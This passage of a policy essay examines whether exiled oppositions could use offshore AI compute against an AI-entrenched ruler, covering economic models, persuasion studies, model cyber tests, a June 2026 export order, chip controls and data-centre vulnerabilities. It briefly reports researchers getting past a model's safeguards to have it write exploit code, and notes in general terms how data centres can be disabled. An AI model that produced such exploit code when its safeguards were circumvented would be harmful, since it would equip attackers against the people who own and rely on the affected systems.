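He concludes that the timing of a follower's action may matter more than its strength. His results support this for leads with a positive t, where strong denial prevents about a quarter of the 100-fold gaps if it begins early enough. In the other runs strength seems to matter more, since strong denial works about equally well across the early starting points he tries, and at the fivefold point it succeeds three times as often as weak denial.

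Exiles could not carry out either policy themselves. They would have to persuade the countries that make chips and chipmaking machines to cut off the ruler while his lead still looked modest. Those countries would immediately lose a large customer in return for protection against a danger that might never arrive. Sytsma warns that followers who wait for proof may act too late.

### If some work still needs people

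Like Davidson's growth argument, RAND's model assumes that AI can replace people in every kind of work, so a shortage of workers never holds the leader back. In an appendix, Sytsma relaxes this strong assumption, using a formula in which AI is an imperfect substitute for people. The effect of this change depends on how much work AI already does. If AI does sixteen times as much work as people, 1 percent more AI adds 0.94 percent to total effective labour under full replacement and 0.80 percent under moderate substitution (an elasticity of 2). If AI does only a tenth as much work as people, the figures are 0.09 and 0.24 percent, so extra AI adds more labour when substitution is imperfect. Sytsma is therefore right that relaxing the assumption doesn't necessarily prevent a decisive advantage, although the appendix contains no new simulations.

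His formula covers only cases where enough AI can make up for a shortage of people. If only people could do some essential jobs, then at a given level of technology, adding more AI would eventually stop raising output, and the leader's income would grow much more slowly. The leader would also still depend on people who could refuse to work for him.

Other simplifications may exaggerate how far leads grow. The model assumes that followers do not try harder as they fall further behind. Sytsma notes that if they did, some gaps that grow without limit in the model would instead level off, though at a very large size. The model also leaves out new alliances and assumes that the leader's AI keeps doing what the leader wants.

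### A follower without an economy

An exile reserve could keep up in technology without an economy of its own as long as other people kept publishing good models, but those models would not supply it with hardware. Sytsma makes the same point about countries in an online summary of his report, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*. He uses DeepSeek to show that more efficient models can close a gap in capability while leaving the gaps in deployment and infrastructure open.

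In RAND's model, the hardware gap tends to close because the follower invests, finds new suppliers and builds its own data centres. A group that bought its chips with a single donation would do none of this, so its h would be about zero. With h at zero in the stable-gap example, t × (h + μ) is −0.0075, well below the 0.010 it has to exceed, and the lead grows. Without hardware catch-up, the lead grows for any negative t, so copying the ruler's models faster would slow that growth but could not reverse it.

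These formulas describe economies, so for a group of exiles they can indicate only whether a lead will grow or shrink. The growth of the world's computing capacity gives a better idea of how fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch estimate that this capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. If the ruler's stock of chips grew at that rate and the reserve's stayed the same, his lead in compute would grow by another factor of about 100 in four years. This would happen even without an intelligence explosion, and even if the exiles always had a model as good as his.

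A host could prevent this by giving the exiles a fixed share of its computing capacity instead of a fixed number of chips. If the exiles always had 1 percent of the host's capacity, and the host had half as much as the ruler, the ruler would have 200 times as much as the exiles. That ratio would rise or fall with the gap between the two countries, so RAND's results for national economies would apply indirectly to the reserve. The share would still depend on the host, which would have to hand over more chips every year to maintain it.

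Exiles are therefore more likely to start with a 100-fold gap than to face one only after 20 years. Sytsma explains that with such a gap between countries, a leading country that put a tenth of its income into hardware would spend ten times the follower's entire output on it every year. No opposition abroad could win such a spending race against an American or Chinese ruler.

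## How much AI capability an opposition would need

An opposition can do much of its work without matching the ruler's spending on AI. An old model that can translate a leaked budget can still do so however good the ruler's AI becomes, so absolute capability is enough for that kind of task. But breaking into a network that the ruler's AI defends gets harder as that AI improves, so success depends on the opposition's capability relative to the ruler's.

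Contesting control involves both kinds of task. An opposition has to protect its own people and communications, reach the population at home and prepare an administration that could govern. It may also have to help defend its host's networks. Eventually, it or an ally has to match the ruler's forces.

### Protecting people and communications

Many exile groups resemble the companies that *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) calls trailing-edge organisations, which have old software, few security staff and slow updates. The paper argues that most of these companies have escaped serious attacks because skilled attackers are scarce and have better targets, and that AI will remove this protection by doing the attackers' work. The Belarusian security services always had a reason to attack Tsikhanouskaya's office, but a two-person news channel in Vilnius may have been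 too minor to bother with until now.

Most of the remedy is routine work, such as installing security updates promptly. In a British government survey that Murphy and Stone cite, only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing them within two weeks. The WannaCry attack of 2017, which cost more than $4 billion, spread through computers whose owners had not installed a two-month-old update from Microsoft. A model well behind the frontier can keep track of a small organisation's devices and remind people to update them, and the ruler's better AI cannot exploit a flaw that the exiles have already fixed. But someone has to act on the advice. Equifax, an American credit agency, lost the records of about 148 million people in 2017, years after an audit had recommended automating its updates.

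Relative capability matters for flaws that nobody has fixed yet. Murphy and Stone cite an argument by Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) that when both sides invest little, extra investment tends to help the attacker, who needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. When both invest a lot, it tends to help the defender, who can hope to find every flaw in a system that doesn't change. But real software changes, and exiles could not search a whole operating system anyway, so they rely on its maker to find the flaws and send out updates.

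An opposition that relies on software makers to find and fix flaws is in a fairly good position against Lukashenko, because the makers have better AI than his government does. An American ruler could order the same companies to tell him about flaws first or to delay the fixes. He would have many flaws to exploit. Woodward and Rogoyski report Anthropic's claim that a preview of its most advanced model found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser.

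They also say that AI does not yet create a way into systems with sound basic security. That may already be too optimistic, since they themselves report that OpenAI's models found a previously unknown flaw during a test in July 2026 and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

### Reaching people at home

Tsikhanouskaya told The Record that the information war "may be our main battlefield" (*How the Belarusian Cyber Partisans are fighting a digital war*). AI would be useful in it, at least once a conversation has begun. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI arguing for it, and then rated their agreement again. The table shows how far each kind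 of persuader moved opinions, compared with a chat about a non-political topic.

| Persuader | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. An older model can also write long replies quickly, so an opposition may need only a certain absolute level of capability to debate this way, though the experiments included only closed models.

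Chips would not be the limit either. The 100-chip reserve in the earlier example could generate up to two billion words a day. At a tenth of that rate, it could support a conversation of this length with each of Belarus's roughly nine million people within three months.

However, when Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. An opposition would therefore have to reach the same people repeatedly. A ruler with his own AI could do this more easily, through state media and any app that citizens need to deal with the government.

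The participants in these experiments were paid volunteers who had no state filter to get past and risked nothing by talking for a median of 14 minutes. Belarusians have fled their country to escape punishment for a social media post, and a 14-minute conversation with an opposition chatbot would leave a much longer record. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a persuasive AI may be unable to reach its targets, because platforms control access and will probably tighten their checks. Whether an opposition can get past a state filter depends on how capable its AI is relative to the ruler's, since the ruler can use better AI to recognise forbidden traffic. The ruler can also switch off the connection without using AI.

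The exiled Belarusian opposition does reach people at home. Myers (2025) reports in *The Strategic Potential of Democratic Exiles* that exiled media became the source Belarusians relied on most for the truth about their country, and that readership jumped when Russia invaded Ukraine. He wrote for the German Marshall Fund, which finances such groups and has an interest in their success. A Chinese ruler would start with a filter that already blocks many foreign platforms, and an American ruler would have legal power over the companies that run those platforms.

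Changing minds may not be a Belarusian opposition's greatest need. In a poll a month after the 2020 election, nearly 30 percent of respondents said they had taken part in a protest, and the government still defeated the protests by arresting people. AI persuasion might be more useful to exiles seeking donations abroad, where no censor would block it. Belarusian exiles already run crowdfunding campaigns to pay for prisoners' fines and lawyers. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person and professional canvassers raised them by about 7 pence, although neither had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later.

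The opposition would have to check what its AI told people. In the opinion experiments, the total number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were less accurate. An opposition known for reliable news could lose that reputation if its chatbot made false claims.

### Preparing an administration

How well exiles can draft an electoral law or a first budget depends almost entirely on the absolute capability of their own AI, because the ruler's AI cannot make their draft any worse. According to TASR, Tsikhanouskaya's Warsaw office will host political and diplomatic training and offer legal advice. A downloadable model running on modest hardware could help with all of this.

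Exiles are more likely to be short of information than of AI capability. Myers writes that Tsikhanouskaya's team has struggled to stay connected with citizens inside Belarus, and a model cannot supply information about a ministry if nobody has collected it.

A new government would find it harder to take over a state that already runs on AI. In Minsk, it could keep most of the current civil servants. But if a ruler had replaced his tax inspectors and clerks with AI systems loyal to him, his successors would have to trust those systems or replace them. The reserve could supply the models, but running a country's administration takes far more chips than drafting its laws. For the United States or China, no reserve would be big enough, so the new government would need the ruler's own data centres intact.

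### Defending the host's networks

A host country that shelters the ruler's exiled opponents can expect attacks on its own hospitals, banks and ministries. The exiles might offer to help defend them. How much they could help depends partly on how their AI models compare with the attacker's.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives some idea of how far Kimi K3 trails the leading closed models. The two institutes tested K3 in July 2026 on the same 32-step simulated network that AISI used for GLM-5.2. K3 completed the network in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the best closed models. On average it reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American closed models. On a separate benchmark of 41 recent software flaws, the leading closed models achieved the most serious outcome on 20 flaws on average,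 and K3 on none.

The simulated network was easier to attack than a real one. It had no active defenders, the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the testers had built a route through it and provided the initial access. They had also switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get the same results. TechInformed notes that the later steps take more work and specialist knowledge, so K3 probably did less than half of the work on average. With only ten attempts, one success is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1 percent to above 40 percent.

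UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it has access. Many organisations in any host country have networks like these, if the British survey is a guide. Like the exiles, they could use a model as good as K3 to fix known flaws. The host would want AI as good as the attacker's to defend against flaws that nobody knows about.

Poland could buy enough AI capability to defend exiles from Belarus against its government's hackers, who would have to use downloaded models, rented ones or whatever Russia gave them. Against an American or Chinese ruler, who would attack with frontier models, a host country might have nothing better to offer than the open-weight models the exiles already had.

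### Why the number of copies matters

A weaker model can make up for some of its disadvantage by trying more often. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At K3's success rate of one in ten, ten attempts give a 65 percent chance of at least one success, and 22 attempts give 90 percent. A model that succeeds six times in ten needs only three attempts to reach 94 percent. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British government figure of only about £65 for a full attempt on a simulated company network with a model from early 2026.

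Real attempts are not independent, because a failed one can alert the defenders. The same British agency found that attacks by current models tend to be noisy. Running more copies also helps little with a task the model never completes. For example, a thousand runs of K3 might not produce the outcome it did not reach on any of the 41 flaws.

The ruler would gain far more from this than the exiles, because he has more chips. The test allowed each attempt 100 million tokens. A 100-chip reserve processing at most three billion tokens a day could make up to 30 such attempts daily, while a ruler with a million of the same chips could make up to 300,000. Thirty long security checks a day would be plenty for an organisation with a few dozen computers, but too few for a whole country. Murphy and Stone argue that the supply of skilled people used to limit the number of attacks. If AI replaces those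 people, the limit becomes the number of copies an attacker can run.

### What Belarusian technologists have achieved

Belarus had a large technology industry in 2020, and much of it turned against Lukashenko. The Kennan Institute reports that more than 2,500 representatives of IT companies signed an open letter against the crackdown. Mikita Mikado, who founded the software company PandaDoc, raised money for police officers who resigned in protest, and a foundation later took over the work. Myers credits programmers abroad with crowdfunding platforms and says they reportedly contributed to an election-monitoring platform that helped expose the fraud. None of this required better technology than the government's. Mikado's fund made it easier for police officers to refuse orders, which would not help if machines did their work.

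The Cyber Partisans, an anonymous group of hackers that formed after the election, went further. CEPA, an American think tank, says they hide their identities partly to protect relatives in Belarus, which suggests that some members live abroad. Kirichenko (2025), in *In the digital shadows, Belarusian cyber partisans unnerve Lukashenka*, credits them with disrupting the railways in 2022 to slow Russian troop movements and disrupting a large state fertiliser plant. They also leaked 40,000 messages sent through the Belarusian KGB's website. Their spokesperson says this exposed dozens of recruited foreign agents, but a security analyst in the same article speaks of 40,000 exposed informants, so accounts of the group's successes need some caution.

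Many of the claims about the Cyber Partisans' attacks come from the group itself. Pozirk's *Cyberpartisans, Silent Crow claim responsibility for attack on Russia’s Rosstat* (2026) reports its latest claim, of an attack on Russia's statistics agency. An attack on the airline Aeroflot in 2025 did have visible effects. Reform.news' *Russian Supreme Court Declares Cyber Partisans an Extremist Organisation* reports that Aeroflot had to cancel flights and that Russian prosecutors opened a criminal case. Lukashenko has said that cyber weapons scare him more than nuclear ones.

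The group that did all this reportedly had about 30 people in 2022, only a handful of whom did the hacking. They benefited from a weak opponent. Their spokesperson told Kirichenko that the Belarusian government is short of skilled staff and cannot defend itself effectively. The group also had trouble finding volunteers with the right skills who would stay.

AI may already be easing that shortage. UNIAN's *Белорусские хакеры сменили главную цель*, a June 2026 Ukrainian news report relaying a Forbes article, quotes the spokesperson as saying that membership had stayed level over the past year because AI had become an important tool for expanding the group's work. Over the same period, the group had moved on to Russian networks, which she called much better protected. This is the group's own account, but it is the closest thing to direct evidence that AI can help a few exiles do much more.

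Lukashenko is still in power. The group's spokesperson told bne IntelliNews that physical operations are "much more influential at the end of the day", especially in war. The group also worked with railway workers who carried out sabotage. A ruler with frontier AI would be harder to hack than Lukashenko's government, and once he had automated his railways, he would employ fewer workers who could help the hackers.

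### Matching the ruler's forces

Some Belarusians wanted Tsikhanouskaya to raise an army in exile, like Charles de Gaulle. The analyst Artyom Shraibman told The Economist's *Meet the hackers* that they were disappointed to get a "diplomat-in-chief". Other Belarusians are fighting Russia in a volunteer regiment of Ukraine's armed forces. Its commander told Forbes, according to UNIAN, that it will be possible to remove Lukashenko only after Russia is defeated.

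Military pressure recently won concessions from Lukashenko that Belarusian exiles could not. In June 2026 Ukraine gave him an ultimatum to remove relay stations that were helping Russia. Shraibman (2026), in *Lukashenko's Concessions to Kyiv Reflect Russia's Weakness*, attributes his willingness to comply to the damage that Ukrainian drones and missiles had done in Russia. Ukraine has an army and an arms industry, and a good AI model alone would not have given the exiles either.

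Relative capability matters more in armed conflict than in any other task, but an opposition doesn't always have to match all of the ruler's forces. As long as the ruler relies on human soldiers, the opposition can try to persuade some of them to stay in their barracks, and an older model could help it work out whom to approach and what to offer. Against automated forces, it would need AI close to the ruler's best, chips to run many copies of it, and weapons.

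The Belarusian opposition could get weapons from a neighbouring state and AI from foreign companies. The main obstacle is Russia, which backed Lukashenko in 2020 and could do so again. Exiles opposing an American or Chinese ruler with automated forces would have models months behind the ruler's and at most a hundredth as many chips. Only another major power could supply what they lacked.

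## Whether offshore compute can run without the entrenched state's consent

A reserve can help exiles only if it keeps running after the ruler wants it shut down. An American ruler could cut off a model the exiles rent, refuse to sell them more chips, try to disable the chips they already have, or bomb the building that houses them. These measures would take anywhere from hours to years to work. The clearest evidence is on rented models and comes from the order that took two of Anthropic's models offline in June 2026.

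### The June 2026 order

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos had fewer and went to a few trusted partners for defending networks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers then found a way past Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same code.

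The government had by then seen Amazon's findings. At 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, barring it from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that this included foreigners in the United States and the company's foreign employees. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* relays a Bloomberg report on the letter. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing over the order. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone but kept its other models on.

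Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company in confidence that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security notes that the Commerce Department sends such letters fairly regularly to stop chips and chipmaking equipment going to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls Lutnick's letter the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

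The order's legal basis was doubtful. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that American companies keep their models' weights in the United States and sell access over the internet, so it is unclear what they export. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the order relied on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but applied to foreigners from every country. Four members of Congress from both parties wrote to Lutnick on 18 June asking for an explanation (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued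 on 23 June.

Anthropic got its models back by negotiating. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of organisations and their foreign staff, for Mythos only, and kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls but reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, while Anthropic was still seeking approval to give Mythos to more foreign partners. Legion dropped its suit after access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) notes, so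 the court never ruled in that case on whether the order was legal.

The episode shows that the American government can end foreigners' use of a rented model within hours, even with a weak legal case. An entrenched ruler could leave the order in place. But the episode shows very little about chips that exiles own, since a server in Warsaw running a downloaded model would have worked just as well on 13 June as on 11 June. The order matters to such a server mainly because a similar letter could stop Nvidia from shipping spare parts to it.

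### From chip design to electricity

The buyer of an accelerator, or AI chip, needs software, spare parts and electricity for as long as the chip runs. The table covers the stages from design through lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon, to the data centre. For each one, it shows what would happen to a working reserve if someone at that stage refused to help.

| Stage | Who mainly controls it | Effect on chips already running |
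|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia and other American firms; Huawei in China | None, but no newer chips |
| Lithography | ASML in the Netherlands | None |
| Fabrication | TSMC in Taiwan | None, but no replacements |
| Memory | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea; Micron in the United States | None, but no replacements |
| Firmware and drivers | The chip's designer | Unfixed security flaws, probably within months |
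| Spare parts | Chip, server and network equipment makers | Gradual loss over years |
| Power and cooling | The host and its utilities | Shutdown at once, or when the generators run out of fuel |

The chokepoints at the top of the table therefore matter least for chips that have already arrived. The ruler could use ASML and TSMC to keep the exiles from adding chips, but not to stop them from running the ones they already had.

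Firmware and drivers are the main exception. Firmware is the built-in software that starts and manages a chip, and a driver lets the rest of the computer use the chip. Nvidia's chips accept only firmware that the company has cryptographically signed, so exiles could keep the version they had but not write their own. They could protect an outdated cluster by disconnecting it from the internet, but it would then be less useful for anything that needs a connection, such as talking to people in Belarus. A new open-weight model might also need a newer driver, which would make the reserve's models harder to keep replacing.

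The United States already regulates several of these stages beyond its borders. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that, under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere that provides more than a set amount of remote computing to companies based in China and certain other countries. TechCrunch estimates that the limit is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres must also check who owns their customers. A Chinese exile group registered in Berlin should pass, but it might have to prove that nobody in China controls it.

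The same rule makes it harder to put a reserve outside both powers' camps. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* lists Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand as countries for which exporters now need a licence, and Holland & Knight add the United Arab Emirates. There are exceptions, mainly for companies linked to the United States. Opponents of an American ruler might have hoped to find a host among these countries that depends on Washington less than Poland does. But the ruler would inherit a licensing system that lets him refuse these countries new chips.

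A host that tried to design its own chips would face another part of the rule, which requires TSMC and other manufacturers to get a licence before handing over certain advanced chips unless the United States recognises the designer. Firms based in Israel, a close American ally, cannot qualify under one of the two categories of recognised designer and have to seek individual approval. The host could avoid this restriction by buying Chinese-made chips, if Beijing had any to spare and were willing to sell them.

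### Finding a chip and switching it off

To stop a chip that is already abroad, a ruler would have to find it or disable it remotely. Congress is close to requiring a way to find it. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require advanced chips sent abroad to have a tracking or inventory system that can prevent their diversion to countries such as China. In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The defence bill had not yet passed, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

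The Commerce Department would choose the tracking method. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company declarations and the toughest option, signals that a chip sends when it comes online. The version of the bill that a House committee passed in March, as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement on chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. Under that wording, a chip that arrived before the requirement took effect and has not moved since might be exempt, although the final text may differ and Rehman has no legal training.

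Even the strictest of these methods would only locate a chip. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) notes that the act would not let anyone disable a diverted chip. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says that a draft avoided mandatory kill switches and prohibited any feature that could disable a chip without due process. Nvidia claims in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its chips have no kill switches or backdoors. The company has an interest in foreign customers believing this, but a hidden switch would also seriously endanger its American customers if a hacker found it.

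A ruler could still benefit from knowing where the chips are. On 30 November Nvidia announced that foreign neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) must install its Fleet Intelligence software. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes a program on each server that reads data about the chips and sends it to an Nvidia cloud service. It can also confirm that a chip from the two newest generations is genuine. The software already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. It only reads data, so it cannot stop a chip. But if exiles rented from a neocloud, a ruler with access to Nvidia's records could find the data centre and pressure its owner. Nvidia's announced requirement does not cover exiles who run their own servers.

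Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027. It would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and the chip would have to verify the licence before it could connect. Under an earlier plan he described to Reuters, unlicensed chips would not boot up.

Foster's licences would remove much of the advantage of owning chips. Suppose each chip needed a new licence every year, with renewal dates spread evenly through the year. If a ruler stopped issuing licences, half of the reserve would shut down within six months and the rest within a year. Foster has not published such terms, and his bill may never pass. Still, anyone building a reserve now would have a reason to keep older chips that work without a licence, even after faster ones are available.

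### How fast a cluster wears out

Chips that nobody switches off will still fail. Suppose that a reserve begins with a tenth of the ruler's compute, cannot buy more, and loses 9 percent of its chips a year, while the ruler's compute grows 2.5-fold a year. Measured in units of his starting compute, after three years the reserve has

0.1 × 0.91³ ≈ 0.075

and the ruler has

2.5³ ≈ 15.6

The reserve has shrunk from 10 percent of his compute to about 0.5 percent.

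The loss rate can be estimated from a log Meta published in 2024 of the faults that interrupted the training of its largest Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 H100 chips. Over 54 days, faulty chips interrupted the run 148 times and faults in the chips' memory another 72 times. If each of those 220 faults had permanently disabled one chip, Meta would have lost 1.3 percent of the chips in 54 days, a rate of 9.1 percent a year.

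The 9 percent rate is probably too high for permanent losses, because technicians can restart or repair some chips, and one bad chip may cause several interruptions. The next table compares loss rates of 9 percent, 3 percent and zero.

| Chips lost each year | Share of ruler's compute after 3 years | Chips left from 100 after 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.64% | 100 | 100 |
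| 3% | 0.58% | 86 | 74 |
| 9% | 0.48% | 62 | 39 |

The exact rate barely affects the comparison with the ruler, because nearly all of the decline comes from growth in his compute. If his compute grew 3.3-fold a year, Epoch's estimate for the whole world, the reserve would end up with 0.2 percent even though it lost no more chips than before.

Losses matter more for whether the exiles can run a large model at all. A reserve of 100 suitable chips that lost 9 percent a year would fall below the 64 that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3 before the end of its fifth year. At 3 percent a year, this would take more than fourteen years. The exiles could buy spares at the start, and would need about 45 to keep 100 chips running for five years at the higher rate, assuming that unused chips don't fail. They would also need spare network parts, since switches and cables caused another 35 interruptions in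 Meta's run. Meta's log covers less than two months, which is too short to show whether chips fail faster once they are several years old.

Such a stockpile would make the exiles fairly independent of an American ruler for tasks that need only a fixed amount of capability.

### Attacks on the building

A ruler might attack an offshore data centre rather than wait for its chips to wear out. Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates in 2026, even though both countries host American forces. Amazon's customers can move their work to its data centres on other continents, but exiles with a single site would have nowhere to move theirs.

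An attacker can disable a data center without hitting the chips. Accelerators produce so much heat that they must shut down within minutes if the cooling fails, and a large electrical transformer can take more than a year to replace. Sabotaging either would be easier to deny than a missile strike. This matters in a country like Poland, where NATO membership makes an open attack very dangerous for the attacker but offers less protection against an unexplained fire.

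Exiles can hide a small cluster more easily than a large one. An H100 chip and its share of the server draw about 1.3 kilowatts, so 100 chips need roughly 130 kilowatts before cooling. An ordinary commercial building can supply that much, and so could a diesel generator in an emergency. A cluster of 100,000 chips would need about 130 megawatts, with power lines and cooling equipment visible on satellite images. A ruler with a million chips could therefore easily find a reserve a tenth the size of his own, but he might never find one with a hundred chips unless somebody told him about it.

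Spreading 100 chips over three sites would protect some of them from a single attack, but no site would then have enough to run K3. Putting a full group of 64 at each site would cost nearly twice as much as the original cluster.

### A data haven without a host

HavenCo tried to avoid governments altogether. Ryan Lackey, Sean Hastings and their partners opened the company in 2000 on Sealand, a wartime anti-aircraft platform off the Suffolk coast of England. The Bates family had occupied it since the 1960s and claimed it was an independent state. HavenCo offered to host data that customers wanted to keep out of reach of other countries' laws.

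HavenCo failed without any government raiding it. James Grimmelmann, a law professor who wrote a history of the company, describes a business with very few customers, most of them gambling sites. Its fuel and internet connection came from outside. Britain had extended its territorial waters in 1987 to include the platform, so Sealand's independence depended largely on Britain not challenging it. The Bates family had good reason to avoid provoking Britain and became cautious about what HavenCo could host. Lackey left in 2002 after falling out with the family, who took over the company.

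In effect, the founders depended on a family with its own interests instead of an ordinary host state, and no court on Sealand could hold the family to its promises. Exiles who put their chips on a ship or a platform would have a similar problem with whoever owned it. They would also need far more power than a few web servers, and no country would be obliged to defend them. But HavenCo is weak evidence about whether people would use a reserve, because its customers could easily find cheap hosting elsewhere, while exiles cut off from American AI would have fewer alternatives.

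### What suppliers could withhold from the ruler

An American ruler would need much more from foreign suppliers than the exiles would. Most of the reserve's relative decline in the attrition example comes from growth in the ruler's compute, which requires a constant supply of new chips. If suppliers stopped that growth for one of the three years, the reserve's compute would end at 1.2 percent of his instead of 0.5 percent. That is still tiny, so a refusal to supply him would help the exiles mainly by putting him under pressure.

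Some refusals would take effect sooner than others. Nvidia cannot finish an accelerator without fast memory, so a South Korean embargo would cut production as soon as stocks ran out, although Micron could supply part of the shortfall. Japanese companies make most of the light-sensitive chemicals that chip factories use, and these chemicals spoil in storage. TSMC could stop shipments from Taiwan at once. The ruler could seize its Arizona factories, but they would still need foreign parts and expertise. ASML's machines would keep working for a while without its engineers, then gradually become less reliable.

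Japan tried this kind of pressure on a small scale in 2019, when it tightened controls on exports of three chipmaking materials to South Korea during a political dispute. South Korean factories did not shut down, and their owners looked for other suppliers. A supplier therefore has the most leverage before the customer has had time to prepare.

Proposed American legislation would also give Washington more control over the suppliers. The Match Act, one of the other two bills in the defence package, would compel allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland reports that American officials would first negotiate with the allies and then impose controls on foreign companies directly. ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron would need American permission to service restricted machines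 in China. This is a small concession to the equipment makers, because an earlier version would have banned such servicing.

ASML expects to earn about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue in China. A government prepared to make a Dutch company give up much of that business would probably also be willing to forbid it to help exiles. ASML would find it hard to disobey because it makes important parts of its most advanced machines in the United States. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan also rely on American weapons or troops for their defence.

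These countries might still refuse to supply an American ruler if they concluded he was about to dominate them too, but they would have to act while he still needed their machines and memory.

Opponents of a Chinese ruler are in a different position. The Netherlands already withholds ASML's most advanced machines from China, and Beijing has no say over whether Nvidia's chips keep running in Europe. The exiles would need American consent to buy more chips, which they could probably get while the United States and China remained rivals. Lukashenko, who controls no supplier, could only try to sabotage a cluster in Warsaw or ask Russia to do it.

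## Public and multinational compute as insurance

A government that pays for a large AI data centre could set aside a hundred chips for exiles and hardly notice the cost. Many governments outside the United States and China are now building such data centres because they fear losing access to American AI again, after briefly losing it in June 2026. These data centres aren't intended for exiled oppositions, but their chips could serve as a reserve if someone had the authority to let an opposition use them and no higher authority objected.

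### Europe's gigafactories

The European Union plans up to seven "AI gigafactories", data centres for training and running very large models. EuroHPC JU, the EU body that buys supercomputers jointly with European governments, invited bids on 30 July 2026. According to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), company-led consortia will build and run the sites, and the EU and its member states will buy computing time from them.

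EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026), a preliminary briefing for bidders, gives minimum sizes for the gigafactories in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak performance of a single Nvidia H100, so a faster chip counts as more than one. Four sites would have at least 75,000 each and three would have at least 100,000 each, for a total of at least 600,000. The first phase would require only 220,000 across all seven sites.

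A single American site already has more computing capacity than the first phase of all seven gigafactories would have together. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that Colossus 2, the Memphis data centre owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in August 2026. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, the largest site would have about 12 million H100-equivalents by August 2028, around the time the first gigafactories might open. The first phase of all seven would be less than 2 percent of that. Bidders score better if they offer more than the minimum, but they are unlikely to close a gap of that size.

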